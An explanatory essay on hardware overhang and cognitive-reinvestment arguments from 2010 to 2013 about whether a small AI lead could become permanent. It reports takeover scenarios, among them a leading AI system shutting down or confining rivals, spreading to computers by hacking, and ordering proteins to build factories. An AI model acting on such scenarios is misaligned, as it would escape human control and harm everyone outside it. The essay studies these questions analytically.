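# Whether a small lead in AI could become permanent: the hardware overhang and cognitive reinvestment arguments of 2010 to 2013

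## The argument and its five premises

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid chain of improvements in which each generation of machines designs a more capable successor. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Between 2010 and 2013, a small group of researchers in California and Oxford took up two questions that Good had left open: how fast such a chain could run on the computers that exist when it begins, and what would happen to everyone not running it. They argued that a project only days ahead of its nearest rival might gain a lead that the rival could never close.

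Good made his argument in one paragraph of "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted that paragraph in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

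Good went straight from machines that design better machines to an intelligence explosion, without giving a rate of improvement. If one machine improved itself by one per cent, its successor by a tenth of one per cent, the next by a hundredth, and so on, every machine would design a better one but there would be no explosion. Good's paragraph also covers only the first ultraintelligent machine and doesn't discuss a second one that somebody else might finish a week later.

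### The debate of 2008

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, debated that second machine in a long exchange of blog posts. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI system improving its own abilities very quickly.

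Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. Some tools help improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools can all improve one another. UberTool plans to do this rapidly with one such set. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements for its own team until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries, which is what Hanson meant by "take over the world". He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, and then why anyone who laughed at UberTool should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds. He thought effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

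Yudkowsky thought the UberTool comparison left out what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. UberTool's engineers get better tools, but their brains stay the same. In his 2013 report, he made the same point about human history. People gained from agriculture, science and computers but could not reinvest those gains in bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI system could.

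Hanson also expected machine intelligence to bring rapid growth. By Yudkowsky's account, he thought the doubling time of the world economy would fall to between a month and a year. The two disagreed about whether this takeoff would be local or global. In a local takeoff, one project improves rapidly and outgrows the rest of the world. In a global takeoff, many projects that share or trade their advances improve rapidly, and none pulls far ahead.

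### Hardware, algorithms and software efficiency

Both men were arguing about software because a better algorithm can get more out of the same hardware. Hardware is the physical machinery, made up of processors, memory and the connections between them. Engineers often measure its power in floating-point operations per second, the number of simple arithmetical steps it can perform each second. An algorithm is the procedure a program follows to turn those steps into a result. Software efficiency here means how much AI performance a program gets from a fixed amount of computing power.

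Yudkowsky used chess as an illustration. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second and had a rating of about 2,700 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against one another. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a desktop processor running at 2.4 billion. The newer program had about a fifth of the computing power but led by about 500 Elo points, a margin that should give a player roughly 95 per cent of the points in a match. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement in software, because the floating-point figure leaves out the work done by Deep Blue's purpose-built chess chips.

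Adding hardware is slow because it requires more factories, electricity and money. But a programmer can change software in an afternoon, and a copy costs almost nothing. If an AI system can make its own software more efficient, it can become more capable on the machines it already has.

### The texts of 2010 to 2013

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute presented a paper on the hardware side at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010) started from a forecast that several well-known AI researchers had made in one version or another. (Some writers of the period used "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, and others for any runaway technological change.) The forecast was that cheap processors will exceed the power of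 the human brain within a few decades, human-level software will probably follow within another two decades, and human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060.

Critics usually attacked the middle step, since having fast chips does not mean knowing how to write the program. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right, and Sandberg (2010) summarised their answer the day after the talk in *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is the last missing piece, the first human-level AI will strain the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little capacity for more copies. If software is the last missing piece, chips will have kept improving while the programmers were stuck, so the finished program can immediately run in many copies or at high speed. Sandberg called this surplus of computing power a "hardware overhang", and it would make a late explosion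 a sharp one. He added that a sudden breakthrough would bring strong first-mover advantages and a temptation to compromise on safety, but in that summary he did not claim that the first mover's lead would grow.

Two abstracts for a planned book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, continued the discussion in 2011. In one, *The Intelligence Explosion*, Anna Salamon and Nick Bostrom gave four reasons to expect a fast transition after the first human-level AI. First, software minds can run faster on faster hardware, and Salamon and Bostrom relied on the Munich paper for the possibility that such hardware would already be available. Second, software minds can be copied until they fill the available machines. Third, developers can edit and test them far more quickly than anyone can train a human researcher. Fourth, once an AI system is better at AI design than the team that built it, each improvement to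 the system also makes it better at producing the next one.

The other abstract concerned war. Shulman and Stuart Armstrong (2011) imagined a state that gains sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years and uses the time to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals only a few months behind might fall many generations behind in technology, and Shulman and Armstrong thought the leader might then be able to safely disarm rivals that had nuclear weapons. They considered a lead of a few months or years quite ordinary. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet test of 1949 benefited from extensive espionage.

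In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon published a longer survey, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", under the same title as the abstract Salamon had written with Bostrom. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky called the survey a compact overview of the subject. He wanted the discussion to centre on what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI system gains by using its improved abilities to improve itself. He labelled his scenarios with a figure k, the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. He also set a lower threshold for an intelligence explosion than Good had. He wrote that an AI system ought to be able to start one if it matched many fast copies of John von Neumann at building AI, even if it were poor at persuading people, and he guessed that a considerably less capable system would be enough.

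Late in the report, Yudkowsky returned to his old disagreement with Hanson and sketched an "extremely local" takeoff. In this scenario, there are few leading projects, and they keep most of their research secret. Their systems differ so much in design that one cannot easily use another's improvements. The first system to take off does so through an algorithmic advance that nobody else has, and its abilities rise sharply near the end of the process. A seven-day lead then becomes a difference in capability so large that the leading AI can shut down, confine or hold back whichever rivals it chooses. Yudkowsky presented this as one end of a range. At the other end, many AI systems trade improvements, so laggards catch up and leads stay small. He leaned towards expecting the local end.

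### Singletons and decisive advantages

Yudkowsky called the outcome of the local scenario a "singleton", a term he took from Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

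The definition is broad enough to include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton consisting of a shared moral code, provided that the code spread everywhere and enforced itself. He thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form one eventually. One route he described was a decisive lead in AI, whose holder could use superior technology to keep others from catching up. He added that a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology might be "perpetually stable". The idea of a permanent lead therefore predates the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky by some years.

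In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for its holder to achieve complete world domination. An agency with that advantage could form a singleton, but it might decline to or fail.

### The argument in five steps

None of these authors set out the whole argument in one place. The version below is a reconstruction from their separate works:

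1. When capable AI software arrives, existing hardware can run far more of it than one copy.
2. Intelligence reinvested in improving itself yields returns that do not soon fall away.
3. No bottleneck in research holds the process to human speed.
4. Rivals do not obtain the leader's gains in time.
5. The resulting gap in capability lets the leader stop rivals from catching up.

If all five hold, a small lead can become a permanent one.

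The premise about spare computing power comes from Shulman and Sandberg, who argued that the surplus exists if software is the last part of AI to be developed. Yudkowsky relied on this premise less. In his scenario, an AI system might buy or steal time on far more computers, which requires those computers to exist, but it might also rewrite its own software, which requires no extra machines.

The premise about returns adds the rate missing from Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Salamon and Bostrom relied on this premise when they described a cascade of self-improvement, and it is the main subject of Yudkowsky's report.

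In their Munich talk, Shulman and Sandberg attributed the slow progress of AI to serial bottlenecks, steps in research that must wait for earlier steps however many people are working. In Sandberg's example, ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot achieve more than a thousand people working for ten. These delays explain why the software would arrive late, when a great deal of hardware is already available. But for the intelligence explosion to be fast, AI researchers must overcome the delays that slowed human researchers. Sandberg also listed possible limits on the pace, including the supply of investment, the gathering of experimental data and the time signals take to travel. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, includes his list and a rebuttal.

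Hanson wrote the premise about rivals into the business plan of UberTool, a company that keeps its main improvements to itself. Shulman and Armstrong described it more generally as a balance between how fast a project grows internally and how fast technology spreads to others. Bostrom had stated the last premise earlier, in 2005, writing that the holder of a decisive lead could use its technology to keep others from catching up. Shulman and Armstrong gave that premise a military form, in which the leader disarms its rivals. Their leader is a state with months or years to act, while Yudkowsky's is an AI system with a week.

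Three of the premises, spare hardware, lasting returns and the absence of bottlenecks, imply that improvement would be fast. Speed alone is compatible with Hanson's picture, in which the whole world economy accelerates together. A lead widens only if the gains also stay where they were made, and even then it may not last. Shulman and Armstrong described the laggards as generations behind "until their own intelligence explosions", after which the gap might close again. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses the interval to keep the gap from closing.

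The premises are also not independent of one another. Yudkowsky held that large enough returns would produce a single winner almost regardless of the other conditions. He illustrated this with a case too extreme for him to believe, in which a simple trick yields superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it. The runner-up would have to find the same trick within those five seconds, and no finder would have a motive to sell it in that time.

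## Computing power left over when the software arrives

Shulman and Sandberg expected spare computing power if software was the last part of AI to be developed. The amount would depend on how late the software arrived and whether earlier programs were already using the hardware.

### The hardware argument

Sandberg used the name "hardware argument" for the forecast that he and Shulman examined. His *Why early singularities are softer* sets it out in three steps: chips as powerful as a human brain become cheap, say by 2040; human-level AI follows within thirty years; and that leads to an intelligence explosion by 2070. This timetable is longer than the one in the abstract of Shulman and Sandberg's paper.

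The roboticist Hans Moravec gave one version of the argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 reached a few million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he thought was within reach of the brain's power. But they cost tens of millions of dollars each, and scientists needed them for physical simulations that no cheaper machine could run. Moravec saw no sense in using one to develop a single artificial person when millions of real people were available for much less. He concluded that AI research had to wait until that much computing power became affordable.

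Sandberg found the first step "pretty plausible" and the last one moderately so. A skilled AI system can be copied and run fast, and evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research, so a machine could well be better at it. He and Shulman shared the critics' doubts about the middle step. They looked for evidence that better hardware improves AI performance and found a real but weak link in many fields. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets. The spread of computers had also drawn more clever people into computer science. But better software often improved performance more. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but Sandberg saw no equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

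The billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A billion is about thirty doublings. If each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount of ability, as it roughly does for chess ratings over part of their range, forty years of hardware progress would produce thirty modest gains. Progress would look slow even if hardware were the only limit on AI. Shulman and Sandberg's comparison does show that cheap computing power doesn't quickly lead to clever programs, which is nearly all their argument depends on.

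### Early and gradual, or late and abrupt

Sandberg assumed that an AI system's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware its owners can give it. They can use extra hardware to run the system faster, increase its intellectual power or run more copies. Any of these would make an intelligence explosion bigger and faster, so he asked how much hardware would be available when the first human-level system appeared.

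If hardware is the limiting factor, little computing power is left to run copies of the first system. Sandberg imagined that system running on a future counterpart of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer that IBM was building for the United States government. An intelligence explosion could still begin, but at first it would grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. Sandberg expected this early growth to follow Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

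If software is the limit on AI, chips keep improving while programmers wait for rare ideas and slow experiments. The result is a hardware overhang: there is already spare computing power when the software arrives. A shortage of hardware then doesn't slow the intelligence explosion, so it can be sharp from the start.

Sandberg concluded that an optimist about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. On this argument, a longer wait for AI makes the eventual change more sudden, although people who expect a long wait often find it reassuring.

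He considered the sudden version dangerous because most societies would be unprepared and there would be little time to make the AI systems "docile". The spare hardware would also add to the first mover's advantage. If hardware is the limit, the leading project begins with one artificial researcher, but if software is the limit, it may begin with a thousand while everybody else has none. The same cheap hardware would serve a rival just as well, however, once the rival had the program.

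None of the remedies Sandberg considered looked easy. Governments and researchers could build institutions in advance to limit arms races and the spread of the technology, but few people have a reason to maintain elaborate protection against an event that seems unlikely. Someone could slow Moore's law on purpose, but he asked who would want to. Researchers could try to remove the software limit sooner, but he thought this must be very hard, or somebody would already have done it. They could also try to develop brain emulation, in which a computer simulates a scanned human brain, while hardware was still scarce. But neuroscience might delay emulation too, and spare hardware would then accumulate anyway.

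### The size of the surplus

The surplus could be large. Suppose a laboratory can first afford a computer big enough for one copy of a human-level program in 2030, but nobody manages to write the program until 2045. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it doubles ten times in those fifteen years, so in 2045 the laboratory could run 1,024 (2^10) copies on the same budget.

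In general, a delay of *t* years and a doubling time of *d* years give 2^(t/d) copies. The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Years by which the software is late | Copies if price-performance doubles every 18 months | Copies if it doubles every 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 102 | 16 |
| 15 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 20 | about 10,300 | 256 |

The surplus depends on how long ago the laboratory could first have afforded to run the program that somebody eventually writes. Sandberg instead counted the delay from "human equivalence", the point at which chips match the brain. The two dates are the same only if the program uses computing power about as efficiently as the brain does. If the first human-level program needs a thousand times as much, it uses up almost all of the ten doublings, and its makers can run only about one copy even though they are fifteen years late. A late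 and smooth transition is therefore easier to describe than Sandberg suggested, because the first program could be wasteful or hardware progress could slow down while the programmers are stuck.

Surplus computing power is also easier to turn into more copies than into faster ones. A thousand extra processors will run a thousand extra copies, but they will speed up a single copy only if its work can be divided among them. A project that needs one very fast thinker may gain much less from the surplus than a project that can use a thousand ordinary ones.

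Muehlhauser and Salamon called the surplus a "computing overhang" in a footnote to their 2012 survey. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term to cover any large stock of hardware that its owners could divert to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists, which includes much more than the leading project's own machines. Salamon and Bostrom wrote that AI systems could spread to this hardware by buying computing power or by hacking. Buying would continue until another copy earned less than it cost to run. A project that could do either would not be limited to the 1,024 copies it could run on its original budget.

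### Whether a surplus could build up

Software usually develops in stages, but the example assumes that the program is missing for fifteen years and then arrives complete. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a system slightly below human level before a human-level one. He added that AI a little short of incredible intelligence would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as incredibly intelligent AI would bring.

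Christiano's argument about AI progress in general applies directly to spare hardware. If there is room for a thousand copies of a human-level program in 2045, there is also plenty of room in 2043 for copies of a program that is nearly as good, and whoever has that program has every reason to fill the machines with it. The same is true in 2041 of a slightly weaker program. By the time the human-level program arrives, the machines are already running a thousand copies of a slightly weaker one, so replacing them makes only a small difference from one year to the next.

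Some people concluded from this reasoning that developers should advance AI as quickly as possible. The online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes their argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* If developers raced ahead, the smartest systems would always need a sizable share of the world's computing power. No single breakthrough could then release thousands of powerful AI systems thinking thousands of times faster than people, and humanity would have time to adapt. The companion rejects this plan as suicidal, arguing that researchers are too far from solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

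Another objection to the gradual picture is that a small improvement in a program can make it much more useful. If a research task has a hundred steps and one mistake ruins the result, a program that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds on 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds on 90 per cent. The owner of the less accurate program may find that checking all its failures costs more than its successes are worth, and so use the machines for other work. The threshold may be sharper for hacking. A program that can break into computers slightly faster than defenders can remove it might take over a great deal of hardware, while a slightly slower program might keep none.

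Spare hardware increases the effect of crossing a software threshold, because many copies of the new program can run immediately. It does not create the threshold. If software improves smoothly, there is little for the spare hardware to magnify, so the dispute is about whether AI software improves in jumps.

The recent record mostly favours the gradual picture. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) counts three years from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to ChatGPT, and another three from ChatGPT to o3, an OpenAI model that works through problems at length before answering. The effective compute used in AI development, meaning hardware adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grew about tenfold a year. Developers were using more and more hardware on programs that were still much less capable than human researchers, whereas in the software-limited case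 programmers leave hardware idle until the right idea comes along.

### Chess programs on old computers

Chess can be used to measure what an old computer could have done with later software. In August 2020, Michael Hippke published *Measuring hardware overhang*, which used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. He ran ten thousand matches against slowed-down versions of the same program and, for calibration, several older programs. He slowed Stockfish by limiting how many positions it could examine in a game, then converted those limits into the speeds of older processors. He put the error in his estimates of computing power at perhaps 20 per cent.

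Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400 on 2019 hardware. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip introduced in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. A desktop computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anyone had had the program. Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke's follow-up, put Stockfish at about 3,000 on a Pentium II, an ordinary desktop chip of 1997.

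Hippke estimated that the surplus, at its largest, was worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or between a hundred and a thousand times the computing power. The surplus was smaller on machines older than the 486, because a very slow computer can't do much whatever program it runs. He suspected future improvements would keep the figure below a thousand.

This result also weakens part of the case for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec supposed that Kasparov could apply only about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took Deep Blue's near equality with Kasparov as support for the estimate. But Deep Blue needed so much computing power partly because its program was crude by later standards. If a desktop chip can play as well with a better program, Deep Blue's computing power is weak evidence of how much the brain has.

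Several details make the surplus a little smaller than it first appears. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which a 486 could have used in principle but almost never had. Newer chips also search more chess positions per instruction, so comparing machines by instruction count overstates the old ones by about a factor of two. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, performed worse on old processors than Stockfish did. Hippke warned that if advanced AI depends on specialized chips, the vast stock of older computers may be of no use.

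Readers of the post questioned how far the result applies outside chess. One pointed out that computers never had surplus power for adding binary numbers, because the first method a reasonably smart person thinks of is already close to the best. The same reader said that progress in chess programs since Deep Blue came from many small tricks specific to the game. In research or engineering, better software might reduce the computing power needed by much more than it did in chess, or hardly at all.

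Christiano then asked for the opposite test, with an old program on a new computer. Hippke described his attempt in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He first tried Rebel 6.0, a leading program of the 1990s, but it lost all thousand games to Stockfish, which left him no way to measure the gap. He then compared a 2013 version of Stockfish with one from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. Over the same period, desktop processors available for under a thousand dollars had become about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving the older version that eightfold increase closed between 30 and 50 per cent of the rating gap, depending on which ratings Hippke used, and he attributed the rest to algorithms. He tested only fast games, with about thirty seconds of play each.

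The two tests measure different things. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* asks whether programmers tune each new program to the machines of its day. If they do, a modern program might need only slightly less computing power than an old one to play at the old level, while the old program might need an enormous amount to reach the modern level. The test on old machines fits the overhang argument better because it shows what new software could do with hardware that already existed.

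Even that test does not show that a surplus would arrive all at once. Hippke ran a program on hardware more than twenty years older than the program. In the real history of chess, programmers released a long series of improvements during those years, and people used each one on the computers they had. A surplus existed in 1994 in the sense that a better program was possible, but no project ever gained all of it in one step.

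### Training a model and running it

Modern AI has another source of spare hardware, which Shulman and Sandberg's two cases leave out. Hippke mentioned in passing that creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing power than running it. A developer that has just finished training a model owns or rents a very large cluster of computers, and running the model takes only a tiny part of it.

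A language model is a neural network that handles text in short pieces called tokens. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Let N be the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for any given token. Each takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running the model takes about 2N operations per token. Training requires the same calculation, followed by a backward calculation that works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4N operations. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or about 6ND operations for a model trained on D tokens.

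Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and generating each new token takes 2N. If the training cluster runs the finished model for as long as the training took, it can generate about 3D tokens. For a given D, this number doesn't depend on the size of the model, because a bigger model takes more computation to run, but its developer also needed a bigger cluster to train it.

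A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens over 90 days can generate about 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or 5.8 million a second. If each copy of the model produces 10 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 580,000 copies at once. This example uses convenient numbers and does not describe any particular company.

The calculation leaves out several things that affect the result. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, because they must produce each token before starting the next and spend much of the time moving data in and out of memory. If that reduced the output to a third, the cluster would run about 190,000 copies. Each token also takes more computation in a long document, since the model must process all the earlier text. Developers now follow the main training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and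 training strengthens whatever led to success. This takes more computing power, and a developer that bought a larger cluster to finish all the training in the same time would have room for more copies.

Long reasoning instead reduces how much each copy gets done in an hour, so the number of copies alone is a poor guide to the size of the workforce. Suppose a model needs 360,000 tokens of reasoning to do what a person does in an hour. At 10 tokens a second, it takes ten hours. The cluster still runs 580,000 copies, but together they do only as much of that work as 58,000 people would in the same time.

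*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* defines the "training/inference asymmetry" as the number of AI researchers a developer can run just after training a model. (Inference means running a trained model.) A developer that uses ten times as much training data in the same number of days needs a cluster ten times as large, which can then run ten times as many copies. When developers increase both the data and the number of parameters, the number of copies grows more slowly than the cluster. For example, ten times as much of each requires a hundred times the computing power but allows only ten times as many copies.

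Even if hardware is scarce, many copies of the first human-level system could run at once. Training it might take all of the largest cluster researchers can afford, but that cluster could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. Sandberg's hardware-limited case fits brain emulation better, because an emulation comes from a scanned brain instead of training, and running it might take all the capacity of the first machine able to do so.

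The reasoning in *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* suggests that the surplus would also remain if human-level AI arrived early. If human-level AI comes sooner and from a smaller training run, its developer can run fewer copies on the training cluster. But a small run uses only a small fraction of the world's computing power, so the developer can acquire much more. The developer can also reduce the computing power each copy needs by storing the parameters less precisely, or by training a smaller model to imitate the larger one.

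*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* also reaches a large number, from different assumptions. Its toy calculation estimates that the chips used to train a human-level system could run 40 million forward passes a second. A forward pass is one run of the network, enough to produce one token, so the chips could run four million copies at ten tokens a second each. The speaker compared this with the hundreds of people then working at AI laboratories to advance their leading systems, but added that the first human-level systems might have to run for a long time.

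*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts one scenario with 30,000 systems, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. Together they do as much thinking as 900,000 experts at human speed, which is the same order of magnitude as the 580,000 copies above. The match is partly a coincidence, because a token rate converts only roughly into the speed of human thought.

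All these figures describe a one-time increase. Once the cluster is full, the developer needs more hardware or more efficient software to run more copies. The increase may also be less sudden than it looks, because training the previous model also freed up computing power when it finished. A developer already running hundreds of thousands of copies of a slightly weaker model would get better copies, but not many more of them.

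### Capabilities that start out expensive

An important new ability may also first appear in a system that is too expensive to run in large numbers. Deep Blue, for example, was a one-off supercomputer, and IBM could not have run many copies of it soon after its match against Garry Kasparov. Ordinary desktop computers reached world-class chess later, as programs and processors improved.

Language models can now show the same pattern, because they often do better when they have more time to write out their reasoning before answering, which developers call a chain of thought (CoT). A comment under *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* suggests using this to preview the next model. Before testing whether a new model can design a biological weapon, a developer could give the task to the existing model, with a hundred times the computing power planned for its successor. If the existing model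 succeeded, the dangerous ability would first appear in a model whose ordinary behaviour the developer had already tested, and while it still took a hundred times as much computing power as it eventually would.

The surplus would be much smaller at first if human-level research took far more computing power than the earlier example assumes. If each copy needed a hundred times as much, the cluster would run 5,800 copies instead of 580,000. It could run 580,000 once a later model did the same work with the computing power assumed in the example. The developer would therefore gain the full workforce over the time between one model and the next, and its rivals would have at least that long to notice what was coming.

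Running an older model for longer gives a preview of a newer model's abilities only when extra reasoning can make up for the older model's weakness. The older model may fail at some tasks however long it runs, perhaps because it lacks an idea that the newer one learned in training. The ability to do such tasks could first appear in a model that already needs little compute to run, with the whole training cluster free to run it.

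## Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Once copies of a new AI system have filled the spare machines, they can still become more capable by improving the program they all run, then using the new ability to look for the next improvement. Yudkowsky called the yield of this loop the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He used the first nuclear reactor to explain why a small difference in the yield might matter a great deal.

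### The Chicago reactor

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Their reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. Some escape from the pile, and others split more uranium atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to.

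If k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last. A chain that starts with one neutron then produces 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all, which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially for as long as k stays above 1.

Adding bricks raised k, because a neutron then had more uranium to hit on its way out. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. While the team added the last layer, rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction down. The team then pulled one rod out six inches at a time, and each time the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon, Fermi had the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

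At that point k was 1.0006, so each generation of neutrons was 0.06 per cent larger than the last, and the count took about 1,155 generations to double. The doubling time depended on how long a generation lasted. Most neutrons are "prompt", released the moment an atom splits, but about 0.6 per cent are delayed because they come from fragments that decay later. Prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so it could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

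With the same k, the reaction can therefore double in two minutes or in a tenth of a second. For an AI system, the equivalent of a prompt neutron is an improvement it can use at once, such as a better version of its own code. An improvement that has to wait for a new chip factory is more like a delayed neutron.

Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, noting that uranium bricks never try to push the control rod back out, whereas an intelligent system may look for ways around an obstacle. He was more interested in how Fermi had known what would happen. Past readings had levelled off every time, so anyone who relied on them would have expected the same again, but Fermi relied on his understanding of neutrons and uranium. Nobody understood thinking that well in 2013, so Yudkowsky hoped only for a rough answer about whether a self-improving AI system would fall above or below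 1.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky described three cases and gave the argument for each.

In the "intelligence fizzle" scenario, k is below 1. Most interesting problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, and researchers soon use up the easy discoveries. Somebody may still build an AI system as able as John von Neumann, but it would achieve less than he did because the easy science is gone. Millions of copies would achieve only slightly more than one. People would remain cheaper to employ, and chip-makers would stop building factories because faster chips accomplished so little.

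He expressed the fizzle as a series. An AI system that puts work w into improving itself gains log(w), then reinvests that gain to reach log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first two terms are 6.908 and 6.915. The third is less than 0.00001 higher than the second, so growth stops almost at once.

The series adds a gain in performance to an amount of work, which requires an exchange rate between them. If each unit of performance were worth 1,000 units of work, the series would go from 6.908 to 8.976 and 9.208 before settling at about 9.233. The gain would be larger but still limited. The series also includes only a single dose of work. A system that did 1,000 units every year would reach 9.21 after ten years and 11.51 after a hundred, even without reinvestment, so it would keep improving but far too slowly for an explosion.

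In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, even though it is full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and on this view there is no reason to expect silicon minds to be different. A single AI system would contribute very little compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, so AI would improve mainly through the work of the whole world. Growth would speed up gradually as AI became cheaper and did a larger share of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the account was fair.

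In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the system can reinvest its gains quickly. Yudkowsky argued for this case partly from human evolution, where he saw no sign that each improvement in the brain had needed exponentially more effort than the last. He also argued that an AI system, unlike a person, could rebuild its own mind. By the time the gains from better software and extra computers ran out, he argued, the system would be clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories by email and use them to build microscopic factories that would make much faster processors.

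### Small gains every hour

In a footnote, Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. The hourly investment is far better if the investor can reinvest the gain each time. Compounded over the 8,760 hours in a year, the hourly investment returns about 6,300-fold, and it reaches 100-fold after about 192 days.

A chip factory is like the yearly investment, since it takes years to build and produces nothing until it is finished. Rewriting code can pay off within hours, and renting more computers falls in between. A self-improving AI system would therefore start with its own code and existing machines, which connects the argument about returns to the hardware overhang. Yudkowsky wrote that for this reason his case did not depend on Moore's law continuing.

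More hardware also makes each software improvement worth more. In Yudkowsky's example, a company pays a million dollars for an innovation that improves all its processes by one per cent. That is a terrible purchase for a company worth ten million dollars but an excellent one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, a one per cent improvement in a program is worth much more to an owner running a hundred thousand copies than to an owner running one. Yudkowsky thought extra hardware might even raise a system's k from below 1 to above 1, as extra bricks did for the pile. He saw little way to estimate how likely this was.

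The 6,300-fold figure also requires the last hour's improvement to be as easy as the first. If the hourly gain halved every month, the total increase over the year would be only about 4.3-fold, and the factory would be the better choice. Yudkowsky accepted that changes to the code would eventually reach a ceiling. In his footnote, he explains why an AI system would try quick improvements first, but he gives no reason there to expect them to last.

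### Folding in

Yudkowsky expected the gains to last partly because of what he called "folding in". Engineers have set the pace of improvement in chips, and natural selection set it in brains. When an AI system improves itself, the pace depends on its own ability, so each gain makes the next one come sooner.

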